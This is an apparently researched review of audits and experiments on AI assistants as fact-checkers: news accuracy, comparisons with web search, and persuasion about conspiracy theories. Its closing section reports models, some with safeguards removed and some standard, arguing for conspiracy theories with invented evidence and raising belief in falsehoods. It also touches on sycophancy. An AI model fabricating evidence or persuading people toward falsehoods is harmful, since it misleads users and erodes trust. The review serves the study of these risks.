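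The assistants also cited a fairly small set of websites repeatedly and many others only rarely. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found a similar concentration in an audit of six chatbots on current news. The questions came from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English, but nine of the ten most-cited domains were mainly in English. English Wikipedia was cited most, and an English page about events in India may give different figures from the local press.

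Poor sources may also lead to poor verdicts. In NPR's test, state-aligned websites appeared more often in Anthropic's Claude's answers when it failed to correct a falsehood than when it succeeded. The sites may have caused the errors, or some falsehoods may have had little coverage except from such sites, which would make them harder for any assistant to correct. Morgan Wack, co-author of the Grok study, told NPR about a working paper that supports the second explanation. It found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

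### Two audits from one summer

Two audits published in August 2026 seem to contradict each other. NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots mostly rejected foreign propaganda, while the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims.

NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one that assumed it had (why did this happen?). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also entered the questions into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that three of them displayed.

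An answer counted as a debunking if it opened with an accurate reply or a direct challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at some point, and reached the right conclusion. NPR treated "muddled" answers, which met only some of these criteria, as a kind of failure. On average, chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question about the monastery. Caulfield said a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic".

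In NPR's comparison, chatbots also left falsehoods wholly unchallenged less often than search engines did. The scoring was generous to search, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood, and a real reader might have clicked on a bad link on a page that passed. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it is for most people.

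The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the chatbots, and left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more than half the time, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Many people read these summaries without choosing to consult an assistant, and Google's users cannot turn them off. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

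That objection is partly right about muddled answers. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. A careful reader would have learned something from that warning, but anyone who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen only a false story attributed to a respectable magazine.

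In a five-month trial, Full Fact's staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about claims they were checking, both before and after publishing their own articles, and recorded 39 major errors. Most involved pictures or videos. Grok accepted an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth as a photo from the Artemis II Moon mission. Some errors persisted after Full Fact had published the correct answer, although its list of these is much shorter.

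Several differences between the audits could explain the contrast. NPR's questions were text only and concerned stories that had circulated for up to seven months, all of which NewsGuard had already fact-checked. Full Fact asked about new material, often before anyone had examined it, and a picture without a reliable caption gives an assistant little to search for. Full Fact also queried the models through an API, the connection developers use, while NewsGuard's staff typed their questions into the chatbots. Finally, NPR reported a rate, whereas Full Fact counted errors. How serious its 39 errors are depends on how many answers it checked.

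A later project by the same charity suggests that results depend heavily on the questions asked. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood on any of the more sensitive subjects. But some answers gave outdated figures as current or applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to the whole country, and in a few cases a model changed its answer from one day to the next. Such an error could cost someone money if they were checking which benefits they can claim, and an audit of propaganda would not detect it.

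Both of the August audits also drew largely on false claims, so they are little guide to how assistants treat true ones. People ask about both kinds. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of posts to be true, out of 19,042 on which it gave a clear verdict. An assistant that called everything false would debunk all 15 of NPR's stories, but if Grok's verdicts are roughly right, it would be wrong about half the posts that people on X ask about. Such a tendency to answer "false" is response bias, this time in the assistant instead of the reader. Full Fact did catch a few cases of assistants rejecting something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine but miscaptioned footage of a market fire AI-generated, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

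### News questions

The EBU and BBC audit tested assistants on ordinary news questions instead of known falsehoods. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. This is the result that critics of assistants quote most readily, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited it in July 2026.

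| Assistant (free version, mid-2025) | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included correct statements with a missing or wrong link. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini's problems with links account for much of the 45% figure. The instructions may also have made sourcing harder, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting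 the assistants were using, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the result.

Even so, an inaccuracy rate of one in five is high for questions the public actually asks. The rate of problems other than sourcing varied by question. It was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing. It was 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war and 40% for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. These last two questions are contested, and a rater could mark an answer down for omitting a point of view as well as for getting a fact wrong.

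Assistants were already improving quickly. In answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% a few months later. The 45% describes the products of mid-2025, and it is probably too high for those people use now, because the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions to 0.5%, so assistants were answering nearly every question, including those about events that were still unfolding. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the audit lists another fault, over-sensitivity to the wording of a question, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe.

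### When the fact-checkers disagree

Auditors tend to choose questions with a clear answer so that they can mark the responses, but people on social media often ask about posts that have no clear answer. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the largest study of such requests, covers every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. The total has changed between versions of the paper, and the latest, which Wack and Warren cite, is 1,555,275. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classed only 17.8% of a sample of 169,137 prompts from spring 2025 as attempts to verify something, and found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once.

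The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared the two bots' ratings of posts that people had asked both about. The ratings agreed 52.6% of the time and were opposite, one true and the other false, 13.6% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, they differed less sharply. Wack and Warren found more agreement. A Perplexity model agreed with Grok on 84.2% of the posts Grok had called true and 79.8% of those it had called false. But these percentages exclude posts that Grok rated as mixed or that Perplexity could not resolve. The two studies are therefore roughly compatible, and much of the disagreement seems to be over whether a claim is clear-cut or mixed.

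Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. In the latest version of the paper, Grok-3, a model from early 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). With 188 posts, a gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance.

A simple model shows how much this limits any accuracy figure. Suppose every post is either true or false, and each fact-checker is right with probability q, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

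q² + (1 − q)² = 0.593,

which gives q of about 0.72. An assistant that never made a mistake would then agree with a fact-checker only 72% of the time. If an assistant is right with probability p, the chance that it agrees with a fact-checker is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Setting this to 0.579 gives p of about 0.68. Under these assumptions, Grok-3 was right on about 68% of the posts, although its agreement rate seems to imply 58%.

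The real numbers will differ, since posts can be partly true and fact-checkers who read the same sources may make the same mistakes. Fact-checkers also sometimes disagree without either making an error. If a post gives a correct crime figure and implies a false cause, one may rate the figure and another the implication. Taking the majority view of more fact-checkers would average out careless slips, but it would not settle what the post should be taken to claim. For a contested claim, an accuracy figure therefore partly measures how closely the assistant's habits of judgement match the fact-checkers'.

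Assistants' verdicts are less accurate on finer rating scales. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had chosen. They struggled, but did better when given curated evidence. Picking the label next to PolitiFact's is a much smaller mistake than calling a true claim false, and two careful fact-checkers might also differ by one label. The improvement with curated evidence suggests that some of the errors came from the evidence the models had, not only from how they judged it.

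Political disagreement also affects which bot people ask and whether they accept the answer. People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which matches earlier results from professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. A bias in favour of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, would not easily explain that pattern, because he is a prominent figure on the American right.

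Renault and colleagues then ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test how such fact-checks affect beliefs. Reading them made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. For readers who know little about a claim, the bot's name may be one of the few parts of the answer they already have an opinion about.

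## Are people better informed after asking an assistant?

Experimenters test whether people have more accurate beliefs after using an assistant, because the assistant's accuracy alone doesn't show this. They measure people's beliefs before and after, or compare users' beliefs with those of people who searched the web, read human fact-checks or had no help.

### Assistants against web search

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared assistants with web search around the British general election of 4 July 2024 (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). They first surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the vote. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to look up politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent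 to 13% of eligible voters. Asked where they got political information, 54% of respondents named television but only 9% named chatbots. Among people who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers accurate.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Each participant researched two randomly chosen topics, then rated all the statements again. Some used an assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, all from 2024) and the rest searched the web. The researchers used the other two topics to measure how much ratings change when people answer the same questions twice without researching them.

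Research helped both assistant users and searchers. They came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, which widened the gap between their ratings of the two. On the scale of the study's statistical model, this gap widened by 0.26 more on researched topics than on the others. The benefit was 0.02 larger for assistant users than for searchers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13), and the pattern was similar for each of the three AI models. Research also moved policy opinions in a progressive direction, by about the same amount in both groups.

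Assistant users finished in an average of 17.9 minutes, compared with 19.8 for searchers. Luettgau and colleagues report a time saving of 6–10%.

### What "as effective" means

Failing to find a difference between two methods does not by itself show that they are the same, because a small or noisy study can miss even a large difference. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand what range of differences would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the measured difference lies inside that range. If it does, they have shown that the two methods are practically the same. If the whole interval lies outside the range, the methods differ by an amount that matters. If the interval overlaps the edge of the range, the question is still open.

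In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements and treated any difference within one percentage point as negligible. One method was 4.45 points more accurate than the other, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27. This is a clear difference, since the whole interval is well outside the negligible range.

Luettgau and colleagues treated effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Their interval, −0.09 to 0.13, extends past both ends of that range, so the trial left equivalence undecided by the usual rule, which requires the interval to fall entirely within the range. They count the fact that the interval encloses the range as evidence of equivalence, which is a mistake because less precise studies have wider intervals, which enclose the range more easily.

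The trial does rule out large differences. Relative to the average benefit of 0.26, the interval allows for assistants being anywhere from about a third less useful than search to about 50% more useful. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 60% chance that the true difference is within the negligible range. To confirm equivalence around the same estimate, the researchers would have needed an interval about a quarter as wide, and therefore about thirteen times as many participants. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated", which the data support more firmly than they support the paper's title.

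### Which claims, and which assistants

The choice of statements also affects how much we can learn from the result. The researchers chose eight true and eight false statements for each topic, taking the true ones from reports by think tanks of varying politics. Some of the marking is doubtful. One statement marked true is that renewables provide half of the UK's energy, which is roughly right for electricity but far from right for energy as a whole. One marked false is that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some scientists have claimed this. A participant who learned the facts would have lost marks on both. Such errors make any real difference between two tools harder to detect, because the better tool gets no credit for being right on those statements.

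Most of the statements concerned subjects that newspapers and researchers had covered for years. This helped the assistants, which answered from their training and did not search the web. A model without search might have done much worse on a claim made in that week's campaign.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions they had instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). However, the sycophantic version had access to the user's policy opinions, such as whether immigration should fall, but not to which of the factual statements the user believed. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side and was instructed to use only accurate information. An assistant can use true facts to change someone's opinion of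 immigration without making them less informed, so the trial provides little evidence about an assistant that is willing to mislead.

Search has also changed since then. Many results pages now open with an AI summary, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that these summaries can affect people's views on a topic. A new trial comparing assistants with search would partly compare one AI answer with another, unless the researchers removed the summaries.

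The British trial had no group that went without help. Taylor and Richey included one in *AI chatbots and political learning*. In two nationally representative survey experiments, one on American crime rates and one on vaccine safety, they randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned. They did not differ substantively from Google users in either respect, although people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material they had researched better.

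Google search is a respectable standard for judging an assistant on crime rates and vaccine safety, because both topics have official statistics and a great deal of research. It's a much lower standard for a new rumour. In Aslett and colleagues' experiments, searching raised people's belief in false articles, so an assistant that only matched search would be doing harm.

### An early ChatGPT as a fact-checker

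The best-known negative result comes from a model that is now very old. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment conducted in March 2023, in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. Some participants saw every reply below its headline, some could click to reveal the replies, and a control group saw only the headlines. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

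ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) as false, but reading all its replies did not improve people's discernment. Discernment was measured as belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones. Their score was 4.5 percentage points lower than the control group's, with an interval from −10.0 to 0.9. Human fact-checks raised the score by 18.1 points.

The table breaks down ChatGPT's replies and shows how belief differed between people who saw all of them and the control group.

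| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Difference in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No reliable difference |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No reliable difference |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 |
| False | False | 18 | No reliable difference |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 |

Two kinds of reply did harm. ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false, and belief in them fell by 12.8 points, which lowered average belief across all the true headlines by about 2.6 points. It was unsure about two of the 20 false headlines, and belief in them rose by 9.1 points, which raised average belief across all the false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together these effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop.

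It is unclear why ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines achieved so little, but human fact-checks hardly changed belief in those headlines either. Nearly all of the benefit of human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often after reading the fact-checks. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same benefit. It looked like a good fact-checker because of the number of falsehoods it caught, but confirming true headlines mattered more in this experiment.

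DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the false headlines were older, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT could not look up recent events, and its uncertain replies typically said that something was possible but that it had no information.

The comparison with human fact-checks is also indirect. The researchers added that group between March and June 2024, after the paper's reviewers asked for it, and compared it with the control group from a year earlier. Each human fact-check opened with a definite and correct verdict and then commented on the publisher's reputation. ChatGPT's replies often had neither. Readers knew that ChatGPT had written its replies, but the researchers didn't say who had written the human fact-checks. The experiment shows that a complete set of correct fact-checks works better than a patchy one, but not whether people would discount an equally good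 set because a machine wrote it.

### What newer models change

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.1 and live web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned an assistant about each one, and rated them again. The researchers built left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the assistant, each able to search only outlets on its own side plus fact-checking sites.

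Both versions recognised true headlines far more often than the early ChatGPT did. The left-leaning one labelled 88–91% of them correctly and the right-leaning one 80–86%, compared with ChatGPT's 15%. Both labelled 85–91% of false headlines correctly, which is no improvement on ChatGPT.

Trust followed the verdicts, as these average changes show.

| Verdict | Trust in true headlines | Trust in false headlines |
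|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

(Each cell gives the result of the first experiment and then of the second.)

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of verdicts matters. Suppose people always react to each kind of verdict as they did in the first experiment. With an assistant that is right about nine headlines in ten and wrong about the rest, trust in true headlines would rise by 0.74 points and trust in false ones would fall by 0.66, so the gap between them would widen by 1.4 points. With ChatGPT's verdicts from 2023, the change in trust in true headlines would be

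(0.15 × 0.93) − (0.20 × 0.96) − (0.65 × 0.63) = −0.46,

and trust in false ones would change by

−(0.90 × 0.78) − (0.10 × 0.49) = −0.75.

The gap would widen by only 0.29 points, about a fifth as much. Trust would fall in both true and false headlines, so most of the effect would be a general rise in scepticism.

Newer models have therefore mostly fixed the first problem, which was rejecting or failing to confirm true headlines. The mistake is still as damaging when it happens, since a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. Uncertain verdicts on false headlines seem to have become less harmful, since they lowered trust in those headlines in both experiments. The wording may explain this, because "unverifiable" sounds like a warning, whereas ChatGPT's "it is possible that" may have sounded like mild support.

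The design favoured the assistants because He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the assistants to cite such sites where possible. An assistant could therefore often repeat a verdict that a human had already published. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without an assistant, so some of the change could come from taking a second look. Renault and colleagues also found a gain in accuracy in an experiment with Grok and Perplexity that did not depend on this design.

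If the assistant never made a mistake, its effect would show how far people are willing to follow it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) came close to this in an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated a political statement on a five-point scale and could change their rating after seeing other responses. The control group saw three other participants' answers, while the other group saw two answers and a message from a bot using GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had told the bot whether the statement was true, and it drew on news articles and adapted its argument to the reader's likely taste in news sources and style of reasoning.

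People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group. About 70% of them chose to follow the bot at least once, as one might follow an account on social media, and they also tended to follow people with more accurate views. Nobody saw a bot with a generic message, so we can't tell whether personalizing the message helped. Although the bot had the correct answer, it moved people only 0.25 points more than the control group, perhaps because it had one short message and had to compete with two other participants.

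### Assistants that search, against people who search

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that retrieves evidence from the web with people's own searches. The 961 American participants judged whether claims were supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The claims were about international relations, public health and domestic politics, and included rumours from July and August 2025.

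| Help | Share of claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Unrelated news articles | 59.1% |
| Own search | 73.2% |
| Assistant, with a summary and suggested verdict | 84.0% |
| Assistant, with evidence to explore and no verdict | 83.5% |

The assistant's advantage of about 11 points over searching is the largest in any of these comparisons, but it should be discounted somewhat. The researchers added the people who searched for themselves in a later phase, so participants were not randomly assigned to search or use the assistant, although the groups were similar in age, education and politics. The searchers could use any tool they liked, and some may have asked a chatbot. The claims came from collections that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and the version with a verdict also displayed the fact-checker's classification. Some of the gain may have come from the assistant finding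 the existing fact-check when the searchers didn't. That still helps someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true, but it is weaker evidence of how well the assistant would handle rumours that no one has checked.

Other comparisons find a smaller difference in accuracy between AI tools and ordinary search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary search when the model was correct. This accuracy result leaves out cases in which the model was wrong, which is when people most need protection.

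In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) studied debates instead of factual claims. Their 194 participants, most of whom lived in sub-Saharan Africa, used either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a search engine to read about a question such as whether schools should require uniforms. Chatbot users then listed an average of 2.77 arguments they had not given before, and searchers listed 2.58. The researchers also scored the quality of participants' reasoning from 0 to 4, and the results were also nearly identical, at 2.82 for chatbot users and 2.85 for searchers. Chatbot users took longer, about eight minutes compared with five and a half for searchers, while Luettgau and colleagues found the opposite.

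This study, too, had so few participants that finding no difference doesn't rule one out. Given the standard errors, chatbot users could have come away with up to 0.8 more arguments than searchers, or up to 0.4 fewer. The topics were also familiar, so participants may have had little left to learn. Neither measure records whether an argument is true, so a list of four arguments about whether social media is good for society would count as four even if one had a false premise.

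### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' accuracy. In 2023, ChatGPT judged 21 of 40 headlines correctly, or 52.5%. In the first section's example, an assistant had to be right about 53% of the time to match having no help and about 70% of the time to beat a web search. The comparison is loose because an "unsure" reply differs from a wrong one, but an average effect near zero is unsurprising at that accuracy. An assistant that was right about 70% of the time would be much better than no help but only as good as Google, which is the pattern Taylor and Richey found. On claims that someone has already checked, GPT-5.1 and the retrieval system in *Althea* are well above the first threshold and probably above the second.

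Users also have to accept the correct answers. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on subjects from skin cancer to news headlines. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Most of the AI systems gave only a label or a probability. Participants in the GPT-5.1 experiments could read an explanation, see sources and ask further questions, which may be why their trust changed so readily, in both the right and wrong directions.

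The type of claim matters as much. On subjects with years of coverage, a search engine and an assistant draw on much the same material, and people learn about the same amount from either. On specific rumours that fact-checkers have already examined, an assistant can find and explain the verdict faster than most people would. Evidence on whether assistants help is thinnest for claims that remain unsettled because good sources conflict or provide too little information. On a standard set of fact-checked claims, the *Althea* system scored 0.80 out of 1 at identifying refuted claims and 0.68 at supported ones, but 0.23 at claims whose evidence was mixed or insufficient. These are F1 scores, which are high only if a system finds most of the claims in a category and seldom puts others there by mistake. The three other systems tested scored even lower on claims with mixed or insufficient evidence.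 None of these trials compared an assistant that can search the web with a search engine on stories only a day or two old.

Finally, most of the experiments made people use an assistant or showed them its message, including the dialogues in *Just the Facts* (2026), where GPT-4 discusses a conspiracy theory with someone who believes it. Outside experiments, people choose whether to ask, and they may choose for reasons that reduce the benefit. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants decide whether to reveal ChatGPT's replies, about half opened most of them and the rest opened only a few. For false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, belief was 29 points higher among people who had opened the reply. The replies probably did not cause this, because people who read every reply showed no such increase. Instead, some participants seem to have decided to believe a headline, opened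 the reply hoping for support, and then disregarded it.

Choosing which assistant to ask did less harm. In the second GPT-5.1 experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Correct verdicts still changed their trust at least as much as in the first experiment, where everyone used both versions.

How people ask may matter too. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations about political issues with a chatbot that guided users through news articles without giving them the answers. Fuller explanations went with greater gains in knowledge only when the user's messages showed signs of active reasoning. Longer conversations mainly benefited people who reflected on what they read and felt able to understand politics. The study had no comparison group, and people who reason more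 in conversation may learn more from any source, so this is weak evidence that engagement itself causes the gains. But it fits a common worry that average gains among paid participants may overstate what people learn in ordinary use, because participants have to spend several minutes on a topic they might otherwise have asked only one question about.

Many people never ask an assistant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that few chatbot users ever raise any given political topic. If one person in ten asked an assistant about a rumour, and their accuracy rose by the 25 percentage points that separated *Althea*'s users from people with no help, accuracy across the population would rise by 2.5 points.

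## Do assistants persuade as well for falsehoods as for truths?

Most of the assistants described so far were told to inform people or given no special instructions. Researchers have also told assistants to argue for one side of a dispute and measured how far people's beliefs moved. If only good evidence changes people's minds, assistants should be less likely to persuade them when arguing for a falsehood than when arguing for the truth.

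### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This research began with an attempt to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with counter-evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

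The journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that, according to the notice, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, in which the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

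*Just the Facts* tested which part of the conversation persuades people. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 American believers talked to GPT-4, and the researchers changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
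| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version, which left out facts, was clearly less persuasive. It also used many more stories and appeals to empathy, so the experiment compared facts with those substitutes. Each variant had about 130 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of the other features may have small effects.

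The second experiment tested GPT-5.2 with 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a debunking conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. A single message that answered the person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect does not depend on an extended conversation.

The effect also doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. People who trusted AI more were somewhat easier to persuade, but those with low trust still moved by more than ten points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that debunking works even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins,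 Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checking by a model on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. They became less confident in those claims both when the model tailored its fact-checking to their information and when it tailored it to their values, with no significant difference between the two.

These results suggest that believers respond to evidence more than psychologists had assumed. But when nearly all of a model's claims are true, an experiment can't show whether people respond only to true evidence or to anything that looks like evidence.

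### When little is known yet

Old conspiracy theories are an easy case for a model, because people have spent years collecting the evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same method within days of two attacks. The first experiment had 789 participants and began three days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The second had 1,982 and began six days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered the people who held a conspiratorial view of the event, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. Some discussed it with a version of Google's Gemini, some read a list of 15 established facts, and some debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

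In the Trump experiment, people's belief in their own theory fell 7.0 points more after the Gemini conversation than after the chat about pets. In the Kirk experiment, it fell 7.5 points more. Belief also fell more after the Gemini conversation than after the list of facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively. The list therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than the pet chat did, perhaps because it did not address the reasons people had given.

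When few facts were available about the Trump gunman, Gemini spent less of its text on evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. People became less sure there was a plot, but they did not trust the official explanation more, which was reasonable because there was hardly one to trust. After the Kirk killing, when more was known, trust in the official explanation rose compared with the conversation about pets.

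This is the nearest these experiments come to testing an unfamiliar claim without settled evidence, and the result is harder to interpret than the debunking of an old theory. The model had instructions to argue against a conspiracy before anyone could be sure there wasn't one. "There is no evidence of a wider plot" is a reasonable thing to say in the first week, but it would sound just as reasonable if investigators had not yet uncovered a real plot. The drop in belief counts as an improvement only because no evidence has since emerged to support the theories. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not materially change the immediate results.

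The evidence that the conversations made people more careful later is weak. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people who had talked to Gemini about the shooting were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. But the Kirk conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. Choosing unsure people meant that both versions of the model argued with the same kind of listener. Another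 AI system fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had altered to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their usual safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence.

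| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as effective when arguing for the conspiracy as when arguing against it, and the small differences could easily be chance. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made no practical difference, since it argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, as often as the altered version did. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

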